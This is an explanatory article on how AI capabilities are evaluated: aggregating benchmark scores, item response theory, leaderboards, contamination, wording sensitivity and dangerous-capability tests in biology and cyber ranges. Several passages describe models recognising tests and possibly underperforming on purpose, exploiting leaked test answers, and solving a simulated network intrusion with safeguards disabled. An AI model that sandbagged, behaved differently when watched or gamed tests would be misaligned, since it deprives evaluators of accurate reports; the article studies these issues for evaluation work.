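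## Combining the scores into a statement of breadth

Suppose a tester gives two chatbots programming, simulation and role-play tasks. The even chatbot succeeds on 70% of each kind. The uneven one succeeds on every programming and simulation task but on only 10% of the role-play. Depending on how the tester combines the three scores, the two look equally broad or either one looks broader:

| Summary | Even chatbot (70, 70, 70) | Uneven chatbot (100, 100, 10) |
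|---|---|---|
| Average | 70 | 70 |
| Geometric mean | 70 | 46 |
| Minimum | 70 | 10 |
| Kinds of task with a score of at least 60 | 3 | 2 |
| Kinds of task with a score of at least 80 | 0 | 2 |

The average supports a claim about typical requests if each request involves one kind of task and the three kinds are equally common. If some kinds are more common than others, the tester can weight the scores by use. The geometric mean, which is the cube root of the three scores multiplied together, suits jobs that need one task of each kind. If successes are independent, the even chatbot finishes such a job 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 = 34% of the time and the uneven one 1 × 1 × 0.1 = 10% of the time. The minimum supports a promise that the chatbot does at least this well on every kind of task tested. Counting the kinds of task a chatbot does competently comes closest to measuring breadth, but which chatbot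 scores higher depends on the pass mark.

A single zero makes both the geometric mean and the minimum zero. GPT-5 averaged 57% on the ten-ability checklist in *A Definition of AGI*, but it would score 0 on either measure because it scored zero for storing long-term memories. The minimum is also sensitive to bad luck. If a chatbot's true success rate is 70% on each of 20 kinds of task, and the tester tries 50 tasks of each kind, the lowest of the 20 scores will typically be about 58%.

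The choice of summary can change which real model comes first. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO* gives scores from November 2026 on tests of software engineering (FrontierSWE v2), business workflows (AutomationBench) and scientific research (Terminal-Bench-Science). The science score in the first row is for Mythos 5.2, which is the same underlying model as Fable 5.2.

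| Model | Software | Workflows | Science | Average | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 69.9 | 51.4 | 74.6 | 65.3 | 51.4 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 61.2 | 53.9 | 64.8 | 60.0 | 53.9 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 65.5 | 41.4 | 68.1 | 58.3 | 41.4 |

Fable 5.2 has the highest average score, but Gemini 4 Carbon has the highest minimum. All three models scored lowest on AutomationBench, and the scores alone can't show whether the models are bad at business workflows or the test is just hard.

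### Separating ability from difficulty

Exam boards have a similar problem when candidates sit different papers, and many of them use item response theory to solve it. The theory gives each task a difficulty, b, and each model an ability, θ, on the same scale. The chance that the model succeeds is

1 / (1 + exp(−a(θ − b))),

where exp(x) means e, about 2.718, raised to the power x. The number a is the task's discrimination, which measures how sharply the chance of success rises as ability passes the task's difficulty.

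If a model has ability 2 and a task has difficulty 1 and discrimination 1, the exponent is −1, exp(−1) is about 0.37, and the chance of success is 1/1.37, or 73%. With the same discrimination, the chance would be 50% on a task with difficulty 2 and 27% on one with difficulty 3. If the discrimination were 2, the three chances would be 88%, 50% and 12%.

At the start, the tester knows only which model succeeded on which task. Software then looks for the abilities, difficulties and discriminations that best fit the whole table of results.

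Two models with the same accuracy can end up with different abilities. Suppose a test has four questions, all of difficulty 0, and two have a discrimination of 2 while the others have 0.5. One model gets only the two high-discrimination questions right, and another gets only the two low-discrimination ones right. Both score 50%, but a correct answer counts in proportion to its discrimination, so the best estimates of their abilities are about 0.86 and −0.86. (Four questions would be far too few in practice.)

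*Position* (Jo and Wilson, 2026) uses this difference between accuracy and ability to argue that every evaluation depends on a theory of capability, even if the tester never states it. Reporting a plain average assumes that all questions are equally informative, while using item response theory assumes that a hidden ability produces the answers.

The second assumption can make the combined score a worse measure of breadth. A question has low discrimination when success on it has little to do with success on the rest of the test. If a test has 90 mathematics questions and 10 role-play questions, the role-play questions may well show low discrimination and get little weight from the software, although they are the only evidence of whether the chatbot can do anything besides mathematics.

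### Joining benchmarks that few models share

Benchmarks tend to saturate within one to three years, according to Epoch AI, so a model from 2023 and a model from 2026 may have no useful test in common. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) compares them indirectly, through other models. Its formula is much like the one above, but uses a benchmark's overall score instead of the chance of success on one task.

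A small example shows how this works:

| Model | Old benchmark | New benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| A | 73% | not taken |
| B | 88% | 27% |
| C | not taken | 50% |

With the old benchmark's difficulty set at 0 and both benchmarks' discriminations set at 1, A's score gives it an ability of 1 and B's gives it 2. B scored 27% on the new benchmark, so that benchmark's difficulty must be 3. C scored 50% on it, so C's ability is also 3. C is therefore two points ahead of A, although they never took the same test.

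The comparison between A and C depends entirely on B. If B had memorised some of the old benchmark and would otherwise have scored only 73%, its ability would be 1, and the new benchmark's difficulty and C's ability would both be 2. Correcting B's score would therefore halve C's lead over A.

The real index has many more links, so a single bad score matters less. It drew on nearly 40 benchmarks at its launch, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index*. A model needs results on at least four to get a score. Epoch AI runs some tests itself and collects other results from independent leaderboards, because developers may report only their flattering results. Epoch AI warns that developers can still optimise for particular benchmarks, and that makers of open-weight models seem to do this more, so the index may understate how far behind those models are.

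The index's scale is arbitrary, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet fixed at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. When the index launched, a five-point gain corresponded to roughly a doubling of METR's time horizon for software tasks.

The blogger thezvi's *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* reports that Claude Fable 5.2 led in November 2026 with 173.4, followed by Gemini 4 Carbon with 169.8. GPT-6.2 Astra came out soon afterwards and joined Fable 5.2 in the top two. The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* reports that first place changed hands 17 times between February 2024 and July 2026, and that a model typically held it for about seven weeks.

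Fable 5.2 leads Gemini 4 Carbon by 3.6 points. That is about three months of progress, as the best score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024. The lead is also close to the margin of error. Epoch AI gave the earlier Claude Fable 5 a score of 162.5, with a 90% interval from 159.3 to 165.8. The index has since switched to a Bayesian method. Barry (2026) says in *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model* that this method gives better-justified uncertainty estimates and allows direct comparisons between models.

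A high ECI score doesn't show that a model can do a job competently. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) reports that Epoch AI tried six models on tasks from its own staff's work, and none met the standard it sets for an employee, including the two at the top of the index.

### Rankings by vote

Chatbot Arena, which researchers at the University of California, Berkeley started in 2023, ranks chatbots without any answer key. A visitor types a request, reads answers from two unnamed models and votes for the better one. The operators, who later formed a company called LMArena, turn the votes into ratings with the Bradley–Terry model, a method from 1952 for ranking competitors from paired comparisons. On the Arena's scale, the chance that model A beats model B is

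1 / (1 + 10^(−(A − B)/400)),

where A and B are the two ratings. A 100-point gap gives 1/(1 + 10^(−0.25)), so the higher-rated model should win about 64% of the time. With a 10-point gap it should win about 51% of the time, which few users would notice.

This is the item response theory formula with a rival in place of a task, and it has the same limitation. No set of ratings can represent a cycle in which A usually beats B, B usually beats C and C usually beats A. Such a cycle could arise if voters bring different kinds of request to each pair.

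In *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025), Singh, Nan and colleagues, several of them from the AI company Cohere, argued that the Arena also favoured large developers. They found that Meta had privately tested 27 variants before releasing Llama 4, which let it pick the one that voters liked best. They also estimated that Google and OpenAI each received about a fifth of all the Arena's data, while 83 open-weight models together received about 30%. Developers can train on this data, and in one experiment, adding it to a model's training raised the model's win rate on a related automatic test from 23.5% to 49.9%.

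LMArena replied that its policy on testing unreleased models had been public since 2024, that any developer could use it, and that it published scores only for models that developers released. It also disputed the paper's count of open-weight models and pointed out that a model judge, not the Arena's voters, had scored the training experiment.

The reply addresses luck better than it addresses tailoring. Suppose a developer tests ten equally good variants, and each rating has a standard error of five points. The best of the ten will look about eight points better than it is, but new votes after release will correct this. If the variants really differ, picking the best one gives the developer an advantage with the Arena's voters that new votes won't remove. The chosen variant may not be better for anyone else. Meta's high-ranking Llama 4 entry, for example, was an experimental version tuned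 for conversation, and the version that people could download ranked far lower when the Arena tested it.

### Ability profiles

A tester can also keep several numbers instead of one. In *General scales unlock AI evaluation with explanatory and predictive power* (2025), Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues used GPT-4o to rate about 16,000 questions from 20 benchmarks on 18 written scales. Each scale rates how much a question demands of one kind, such as quantitative reasoning, specialist knowledge or modelling other people's minds, from 0 for no demand to 5 and above.

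The researchers then measured how often each of 15 language models succeeded at each level of each demand. A model's ability on a scale is roughly the level at which it succeeds half the time, and its 18 abilities make up its profile. For example, a model might reach level 4 in knowledge but only level 2 in reasoning. Because the scales describe the questions and not the models, adding a new model doesn't change the other models' profiles.

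They also trained a program to predict from a question's demands whether a given model would answer it correctly. It beat predictors that used the question's text, by the widest margin on tasks and benchmarks it had not been trained on. Microsoft, whose researchers took part, said the program was about 88% accurate at predicting whether GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 405B would answer correctly. However, for a model that answers 80% of questions correctly, always predicting success would be 80% accurate.

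### Whether one general factor is enough

The case for a single number is that models that do well on one benchmark usually do well on the others. Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024) analysed the benchmark scores of dozens of language models and found that one underlying dimension accounted for about 80% of the variation between models, and three dimensions for about 97%. Burnell and colleagues (2023) found that three factors, which they called reasoning, comprehension and core language modelling, described the results of 29 models better than a single factor did.

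Scores on different tests can rise together without a general ability causing them to. The psychologist Charles Spearman proposed in 1904 that general intelligence explains why people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others. Godfrey Thomson showed in 1916 that the same pattern appears if each test draws on a different mixture of many small, unrelated abilities, since any two tests will share some of them. Dhar and colleagues cite this dispute as a reason not to treat intelligence as a settled concept. For language models, an even simpler explanation is that a bigger training budget tends to improve everything at once.

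Recent models remain uneven. Claude Fable 5.2 beat Claude Opus 5.5 by 74.6% to 58.7% on Terminal-Bench-Science but lost to it by 85.6% to 91.2% on ProgramBench, according to figures that thezvi lists. If one ability determined every score, the same model would have scored higher on both benchmarks, apart from chance. GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 tied in September in the index from Artificial Analysis (2026), but TRT Haber reports that Fable 5.1 was better at knowledge work and scientific computing, and Astra at terminal work and automation.

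The two kinds of evidence are consistent once we account for the range of models compared. The ECI covers models from StableLM-Tuned-Alpha-7B (2023), at 54, to the current leaders, above 170. Over a range that wide, a model's particular strengths and weaknesses hardly affect its rank, but among the leaders they can decide it. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* gives Astra 166 overall, two points ahead of Fable 5.1. Astra scored 170 on mathematics benchmarks but 164 on software benchmarks, where Fable 5.1 scored 167. A single score is therefore good enough to track progress over several years, but a company choosing between the current best models should look at the separate scores.

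Jo and Wilson don't think any theory of capability is best for every purpose. Another theory they describe treats capability as a list of skills that a model either has or lacks. The question "3 + 4 − 1", for example, needs both addition and subtraction. The theory allows for slips by a model that has both skills and for lucky guesses by one that doesn't. It suits a tester who wants to know which skills a chatbot lacks, but somebody has to decide which skills each question needs. Jo and Wilson also warn that all these theories come from research on people and treat mistakes as random, whereas rewording a question can shift a language model's performance systematically. They want testers to publish their assumptions on an "Evaluation Card".

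Dhar and colleagues would drop the hidden ability altogether and measure only generality. They recognise that their basic definition of it, an average over tasks, isn't enough, since one model may fail only on trivial tasks and another only on the hardest. So they plot ψ(h), the model's average success rate at each level of difficulty h, and measure its spread, S, with

S² = ∫ (h − h̄)² ψ(h) dh,

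where h̄ is the average difficulty, weighted by the success rate. Their measure of generality is 1/S, which rewards a model that succeeds up to some difficulty and then fails cleanly.

Under this formula, a model that solves every task up to difficulty 2 and none beyond it gets a generality of about 1.22. A model that solves every task up to difficulty 4 is more capable but gets only about 0.43. The measure therefore makes sense only for comparing models of similar overall ability.

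A curve of success rate against difficulty can also miss unevenness between kinds of task, which matters most for breadth. Suppose programming, simulation and role-play tasks come in the same mix of difficulties, and each chatbot's success rate on a given kind of task is the same at every difficulty. The even and uneven chatbots would then have identical curves, with 70% success at every difficulty. The tester would have to draw a separate curve for each kind of task to show that the uneven chatbot can hardly role-play.

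## What a broad evaluation misses

A summary of test scores can't be better than the tests behind it, however carefully a tester combines the scores. A test may measure the wrong thing or give the model too little time, and some of its questions may have been in the training data. The model may also have abilities that no test covered.

### Tests that measure something else

In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) had 29 experts review 445 language-model benchmarks from leading research conferences. Only 53.4% of the papers presented evidence that their benchmark measures what it is meant to measure (construct validity), and fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks. More than a quarter relied at least partly on whatever questions were easy to obtain, which can bias a test in ways that are hard to notice. For example, a mathematics exam that bans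 calculators uses numbers that are easy to work with by hand, so a model that passes it may still fail with other numbers. The review stops at 2024 and leaves out most tests that AI companies release themselves.

A test may have weak construct validity if it ranks models in much the same order as tests of something else. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (Desai, Truong and colleagues, 2026) compares how 53 models rank on 56 benchmarks. One of these, BBQ, was designed to measure social bias, but its accuracy scores ranked models more like reasoning tests than like other bias tests. One BBQ question states that Maria and John often go to the gym together and asks who is strong. The right answer is that there isn't enough information to tell. A model may answer "John" because it is prejudiced or just because it reasons badly. BBQ accuracy is often the only bias result that developers report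 for a new commercial model, so a model could look fairer than its predecessor just because it reasons better.

The scoring method affected the rankings more than the subject did. Tests scored by a model judge tended to produce similar rankings even when they covered different subjects, so part of each score may reflect the judge's biases.

Because Desai and colleagues published their results, the maker of a new test can run it on some of the same models and see which existing tests it resembles. An even simpler check is to give the test to a useless system. Caban cites a study in which agents that did nothing passed 38% of a benchmark's airline booking tasks, because the right outcome in those tasks was to leave the bookings alone.

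### Too little effort

A low score may only mean that the model ran out of tokens. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026), a study from the UK government's AI Security Institute, gave six models much larger token budgets than testers usually allow. On FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, raising the limit from 1 million to 10 million tokens per attempt added an average of 11.7 percentage points. On Humanity's Last Exam, going from 64,000 tokens to 5 million added 11.9 points. But on SWE-bench Pro, going from 16 million to 30 million added only 0.3 points. A tester therefore can't correct for a small budget by adding the same amount to every score.

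These gains depend on how the researchers counted success. A model could submit many answers, and one correct answer was enough. In half the runs, the model also got feedback on whether each answer was right. On Humanity's Last Exam, the larger budget added 15.5 points with this feedback and 8.3 without it. As with pass@k, the larger gain matters mainly to people who can tell when an answer is right.

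The harness can matter even more than the budget. Starace (2026), in *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, tested five models in three harnesses on general-assistant tasks, such as finding facts on the web and reading files. On the harder tasks, Claude Opus 4.7's accuracy varied between harnesses by 28 points if runs affected by a software fault are excluded, or 14 points if they count as failures. GPT-5.5's varied by only 6 points. The simplest harness also had slightly different tools, which may explain part of the variation.

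Opus 4.7 was the strongest Anthropic model in the study and had the largest gap of all on the harder tasks, although Starace had predicted that stronger models would depend less on the harness. Other evidence supports the prediction. Anthropic reported in June 2026 that earlier Claude models had struggled to play Pokémon FireRed even with maps and other aids, while Claude Fable 5 finished it using only screenshots. A harness that one model needs may be unnecessary for its successor, so testers should check again with each new model.

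Published research often lags behind what the best set-ups can do. Starace cites an audit of 4,766 papers in which the median paper was 10.85 points behind the best models of the time on the Epoch Capabilities Index. At the recent rate of 14 points a year, that is about nine months of progress.

McFadyen and colleagues recommend that testers report a curve of scores against computing budget instead of a single score. If the curve is still rising at the largest budget, the model's capability is probably higher than the test recorded.

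### The same question in other words

A benchmark normally asks each question in one way, but users may word the same question in many ways. In *The Wording Effect*, Thakur, An and colleagues (2026) had a language model rewrite test questions, for example by making them more polite or addressing them to a chef. Another model removed any version whose answer had changed. Microsoft's small model Phi-4 solved 93.4% of school mathematics problems in their original wording. Its score was 99.2% when a problem counted as solved if it answered any version correctly, and 38.2% when it had to answer every version correctly.

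Despite the last figure, a typical rewording may hardly lower Phi-4's score. The study used about 20 rewordings per question on average, and a model with an independent 95.5% chance of answering each of 21 versions correctly would get all 21 right only 38% of the time. The result still shows that Phi-4 is unreliable across many wordings. However, the researchers didn't check their automatic filter against human judgement, so some rewordings may have lost information that the model needed.

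Rewording a test question can easily change what it asks. In *Same Meaning, Different Scores*, Kostić, Fallon and colleagues (2026) replaced words with synonyms in MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, and accuracy fell by an average of 7.7 points across 23 models. Changing the sentence structure while keeping the words lowered it by only 1.6 points. But in one question about the psychologist Abraham Maslow, the synonyms turned the correct answer from "Hierarchy of needs" into "Ladder of necessities", which might make a psychology student hesitate too.

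Rigid scoring can also make models look more sensitive to wording than they are. Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Flaw or Artifact?*, gave models the same questions with 12 different sets of instructions. On one science test, the average correlation between model rankings under different instructions was 0.30 with a rigid scoring method and 0.92 with a model judge, which could recognise a right answer in an unexpected form. Rigid scoring doesn't explain Thakur and colleagues' result, because they used a model judge too.

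A sensible tester would ask a sample of the questions in several wordings, have a person check that the meaning stays the same, and report both the average score and the share of questions the model gets right in every wording.

### Answers the model has already seen

*Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) describes a simple way to detect whether a base model, which has only learned to continue text, was trained on a test's questions. The researchers gave the model a few solved examples and a question, then let it keep writing after it had answered. Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base continued with the test's next questions in order, with the official solutions, and even copied a misspelling, "examble". It reproduced 96% of the programming problems in HumanEval this way, compared with 9% for DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Base.

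The researchers then marked every leaked question wrong and recalculated the scores. ERNIE's average over 20 benchmarks fell from 85.2 to 68.6, which moved it from first to last among four models. This correction is harsh because ERNIE could probably have solved some of the leaked questions anyway. Its HumanEval score fell from 100% to under 4%, which is surely too low. The test therefore gives strong evidence that the questions leaked but weaker evidence that ERNIE is the worst of the four.

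Even a small amount of test material in the training data may distort a model's results. *Quantifying the Effect of Test Set Contamination on Generative Evaluations* (2026) found that very small models trained on data with one copy of a test did better on it than the researchers' formula predicted for any amount of training on clean data. The largest model had 344 million parameters, so the effect on a commercial chatbot could be quite different.

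Finished chatbots usually stop after answering, so testers must look for other signs. One task asks for a four-part harmony in the style of Bach without specifying how high or low each voice may go. When the researchers asked Kimi K3.1 Pro, a Chinese model, to list its instructions, it included all four vocal ranges that the hidden tests check. The model could have guessed them, since vocal ranges are in music textbooks. But an automatic judge found that the model stated apparent hidden rules while solving 9 of 63 tasks, compared with 1 of 63 for its predecessor, a result that is harder to explain as guessing.

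Testers usually deal with leaked questions by writing new ones or changing the old ones. Kimi K3.1 Pro solved 83.8% of a set of 89 programming tasks, but only 68.0% after other researchers changed the requirements or the starting code. The altered tasks may have been harder, which would explain some of the drop. *Fine-Grained Benchmark Generation for Comprehensive Evaluation of Foundation Models* (2026) reports that three leading models correctly guessed hidden parts of newly generated questions less often than hidden parts of existing ones. New questions stop being new once somebody publishes them, so testers also need to keep some secret.

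### Scores near the maximum

Suppose two models score 96% and 97% on a test with 500 questions. If we treat the results as independent, the margin of error on the difference is about 2.3 points, so the ranking could easily be due to chance. Readers often can't tell whether a gap is due to chance, because only 16% of the benchmarks that Bean and colleagues reviewed came with uncertainty estimates or statistical tests. Desai and colleagues left four benchmarks out of their main analysis because the best model was barely ahead of the median one on them.

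*The Benchmark Ceiling* (2026) argues that most of the useful information in such a test comes from the few questions that are still hard and haven't leaked. A tester can report the results on those questions separately, after checking that they aren't hard just because they're faulty, as many were in SWE-bench Verified, but will eventually need a harder test.

A harder test may not stay hard for long. ARC-AGI-3 puts a model in small, unfamiliar games without instructions, so the model has to work out the rules and the goal. When the ARC Prize Foundation released the test in March 2026, people could solve every game, but the leading models scored under 1%. In November, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% on the standard setup and 100% on a setup adapted for OpenAI's models, according to results that ARC Prize verified. Eight months after its release, the test can no longer measure further improvement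 on the adapted setup.

The same model produced both November scores, so the setup accounts for the gap of almost 30 points. The 100% is the better measure of what GPT-6.2 Astra can do. The 70.3% is better for comparing it with Claude Fable 5.2, which scored 79% on the standard setup, though Fable 5.2's lead may only mean that the standard setup suits it better.

### Models that recognise a test

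A chatbot that detects it is being tested could behave differently than it does in ordinary use. It might refuse harmful requests more strictly, or do badly on purpose when testers look for a dangerous ability.

Needham, Edkins and colleagues measured this kind of recognition in *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025). They collected 1,000 prompts and conversations, some from tests and some from real use, and asked models to estimate how likely each was to be a test. Given one example of each kind, Gemini 2.5 Pro would give the test the higher estimate about 83% of the time. Guessing would give 50%, and people scored 92%. The study doesn't show how often models consider the question unprompted, or whether they act on the answer.

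The wider evidence was still weak. Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026) reviewed 19 studies of worrying AI behaviour in *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*. They judged it "weakly implausible" that models had situational awareness, which includes knowing what they are and what situation they are in. One difficulty was that a model can answer questions about itself from memory, without understanding its situation. The review covers models only up to mid-2025, and much stronger ones have since been released.

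Testers can look for remarks about being tested in a model's written reasoning, though a model may recognise a test without writing so. They can also base tests on real conversations, and compare the results with what the model does after release. A large difference would be a warning sign, even if nobody knows whether recognition caused it. (A model can also make the opposite mistake and treat a real system as a simulated one.)

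### Abilities nobody listed

A developer trains a chatbot on text about nearly everything, so the chatbot may learn to do things that the developer never planned. Anthropic gave an example in its June 2026 report. Some gene therapies use a small virus to carry genes into a patient's cells, and researchers modify the virus to make it work better. Anthropic asked several AI models to predict how particular genetic changes would affect the assembly of the virus's outer shell. The correct answers came from unpublished experiments by the company Dyno Therapeutics, so the models are unlikely to have memorised them.

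Anthropic's Mythos-class models beat other developers' specialised protein models at this task, although Anthropic hadn't specifically trained them for it. The result is limited because shell assembly is the virus's easiest trait to predict. But the same skill could help someone design a dangerous virus, and a list of the abilities Anthropic had trained for wouldn't have included it.

Anthropic found this ability because someone thought to test for it. Public benchmarks leave large gaps. Caban cites an analysis of 194,955 benchmark questions that found none about evading human oversight, self-replicating or developing AI autonomously. Some researchers study these abilities separately. Uuk and colleagues found two studies of whether AI systems can copy themselves to other computers, and the studies had conflicting results.

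Testers can search more widely by letting experts from many fields explore a model freely, by reading records of what users have got it to do, or by having another model invent tasks. One success shows that an ability exists, but a failed search is much weaker evidence that it doesn't, because the testers may have used the wrong prompt or tools, or never thought of the right task.

Evaluators can at least estimate whether more searching of the same kind would be worthwhile. Suppose experts hold 200 sessions and note the most surprising ability they find in each. If 30 of those abilities appeared only once, the chance that the next session will reveal a new one is about 30/200, or 15%. Statisticians call this the Good–Turing estimate, and ecologists use it to judge how many species they have yet to see. It covers only what these experts would find with these methods. If none of them knows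 any virology, the estimate could fall to zero while the virus-shell ability remained undiscovered.

### What 300 clean trials show

Suppose a tester makes 300 harmful requests and the chatbot refuses them all. If its true failure rate were 1%, it would have a 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%, chance of refusing all 300. The tester can therefore be 95% confident that the failure rate is no higher than about 1%, but can't rule out a rate just below that.

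In general, the highest failure rate p that is still consistent with n clean trials, at 95% confidence, satisfies

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05.

If a chatbot completes a large number n of independent trials without a failure, the 95% upper confidence limit on its failure rate is about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. This is known as the rule of three. To show with the same confidence that the rate is below one in a million, a tester would need about 3 million trials without a failure.

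OpenAI reported 1.2 billion weekly users in September 2026. If one user in 10,000 made one harmful request a week, that would be 120,000 requests, and a 1% failure rate would let 1,200 through. A fault that could affect any request, such as giving dangerous medical advice, would cause 12 million failures a week at the same rate, even if each user sent only one message.

The rule assumes that the trials are independent and resemble real use. As Wang and colleagues point out, developers can define the inputs of a task-specific system, but nobody can do this for a general-purpose chatbot. Testing a chatbot on 300 short requests in English reveals little about how it handles long conversations in Swahili. People who want to misuse a chatbot also don't choose their requests at random. If each attempt had an independent 1% chance of success, someone who made 300 attempts would have about a 95%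 chance of succeeding at least once.

### What testing costs

Longer tests and repeated trials are expensive. Desai and colleagues needed about 1,050 hours on an Nvidia H200, a powerful AI chip, for their study of 53 models, which would cost roughly $3,000 at an assumed rent of $3 an hour. They kept the cost down by asking each question once and using no more than 1,000 questions from any benchmark.

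Tests of agents can cost far more. In June 2026, Anthropic charged $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens for Claude Fable 5. An attempt at a SWE-bench Pro task that used all 30 million tokens McFadyen and colleagues allowed would cost at least $300, before any discount for text that the model reads repeatedly. Stopping at 16 million tokens would save at least $140 per attempt, and would have lowered the scores of the models the researchers tested by only 0.3 points on average. A similar cut in tokens on FrontierMath would have hidden much of what the models could do.

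Evaluators often drop whatever is slow or awkward to score. Desai and colleagues excluded tests that needed human markers, took more than one turn, used non-Latin scripts or weren't publicly available. Starace left out the hardest level of the general-assistant test and switched off the models' extended reasoning because its cost was unpredictable. McFadyen and colleagues used at most 100 tasks from each of their main benchmarks, and only 12 from FrontierMath. These choices are reasonable on a limited budget, but if every evaluator makes them, long conversations, languages written in non-Latin scripts and the hardest tasks will get the least testing.

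It would be better to start by dropping tests that largely repeat each other. Desai and colleagues found that tests of knowledge and tests of reasoning ranked models so similarly that they hardly measured separate things. A tester who only wants a rough ranking could keep one of the two and use the resources saved for forty-message role-play sessions or requests in Arabic. The tester should still try a few questions of the dropped kind on each new model, in case that model is an exception.

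## Telling harmful uses from harmless ones

A chatbot that is good at programming may also be good at breaking into computers, and one that explains biology well may help somebody make a dangerous virus. To judge how much harm a model could do, evaluators ask it questions about these subjects, give it practical tasks with its safeguards switched off, or run trials in which people attempt a task with and without its help. The trials measure uplift, which is how much more a person can achieve with the model than with other available tools, such as a search engine.

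### Help in a real laboratory

Asking a chatbot questions is the cheapest way to measure what it can do. By 2025, leading models scored higher than experts on written tests of biological knowledge and laboratory troubleshooting. But experts write these questions in technical language, whereas a beginner may not know what to ask or notice that an answer is wrong. A written test also can't show whether someone with the right instructions can keep a dish of cells alive.

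Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, ran a trial in a laboratory. Between June and August 2025, 153 people with little or no laboratory experience worked alone for up to 39 four-hour sessions. They attempted the main steps in making a virus from its genetic sequence: growing human cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus, which was a type used in gene therapy. The researchers randomly assigned 77 of them to use chatbots from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI as well as the internet, and the other 76 to use only the internet. The chatbots ran without classifiers, the separate automated systems that label requests or answers as allowed or not.

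Four people with chatbots completed all three steps (5.2%), compared with five without (6.6%). This is weak evidence that chatbots don't help, because so few people in either group succeeded. Hong and colleagues had planned the trial for success rates of about 40% and 19%. Even if 12 of the chatbot users had succeeded, more than double the other group's rate, the difference would not have reached the usual threshold for statistical significance.

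Other results suggest that the chatbots helped a little. Among chatbot users, 68.8% grew the cells, compared with 55.3% of the others, and the chatbot users did so about six days sooner. The researchers also divided the work into 22 smaller steps, and chatbot users had a higher completion rate on 21 of them. After seeing the low completion rates, Hong and colleagues combined all the tasks in one analysis and estimated that chatbots multiply the chance of success on a typical task by about 1.4. The 95% interval runs from 0.74 to 2.62, so a small decrease is possible, but a fivefold increase is very unlikely.

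The chatbots often gave wrong DNA sequences and recommended the wrong materials. Both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single chatbot, probably because a video shows how to hold the equipment and what healthy cells look like. Part of the problem may have been that users didn't draw out all the chatbots could do, since 40% never uploaded a picture. But people who used the chatbots more didn't do better at growing cells.

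The trial covers only part of what a would-be attacker has to do. The researchers supplied the laboratory and materials and separated the work into tasks, so the trial can't show whether a beginner could plan and finish a whole project. The participants were also beginners using models from mid-2025, and Hong and colleagues warn against using the trial to estimate the worst case. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) states that Fable 5 could give a malicious actor significant uplift. The trial's result and Anthropic's statement could both be right, since Fable 5 is much stronger than the models in the trial and the actors Anthropic worries about include state weapons programmes. Anthropic gives no figure for the uplift, so its statement is harder to check than the trial's result.

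### Breaking into a simulated company

In computer security, evaluators can safely test a whole attack by building a network, called a cyber range, for the model to break into. The AI Security Institute (AISI) has built several. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to finish one of them, which requires a 32-step attack on a simulated small company with weak defenses. AISI reported that the model succeeded in three of its ten attempts.

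AISI then spent five months building a harder range, Zero Energy, and predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. Zero Energy imitates the network of a company doing sensitive research, and AISI didn't plant a way in. The models were told only to gain administrative control of the research department's Windows computers.

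In December, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported that both models had succeeded in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol had never succeeded. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that its median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168. Twelve successes in 12 runs are still consistent with a true success rate as low as 78%, but that hardly matters because a failed run can be repeated for about $168.

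Several conditions made the task easier than a real attack:

- AISI had disabled the models' cyber safeguards.
- A misconfigured router let the models reach protected internal services without first breaking into the machines that face the outside world.
- The network had automatic protection software, but no security staff or AI system responded to alarms.
- One group of Windows protections was off because it didn't work well in the simulation.

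The router error is the result's main limitation. The test is good evidence of what these models can do once they can reach a company's internal systems, but much weaker evidence that they could get that far from outside. Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that AISI plans to test the two starting positions separately in the next version.

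Other conditions may have made the task harder. The models had no internet access or human help, and Zero Energy lacked the old, forgotten systems that real companies often have. AISI considers the results a minimum, because better software around the models or a larger budget could improve them. The test measured the models' own capability and didn't measure uplift, which is how much they could help a human attacker.

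Peter Haigh of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre said that the newest models could perhaps already compromise some British companies' networks without human help, though the result doesn't prove that AI can reliably break into any well-defended organisation or evade a capable security team. His conclusion seems right, partly because the simulated network may be more secure than many real ones, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*.

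A test on real software and hardware by Irregular, a company that tests AI models for security risks, also found a large improvement. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that GPT-6 Astra solved 63% of easy challenges, 30% of medium ones and 39% of hard ones, compared with 14%, 15% and 17% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Neither model solved any challenge in the top category, "Elite".

Developers use results like these to decide how strong their safeguards need to be. OpenAI rates a model's cyber abilities as "Critical" if the model can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets when given only a general goal. Zero Energy is fairly direct evidence that the Astra models can do the planning, but a single simulated network can't show how they would perform against many real systems.

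### Why developers can't just remove the dangerous abilities

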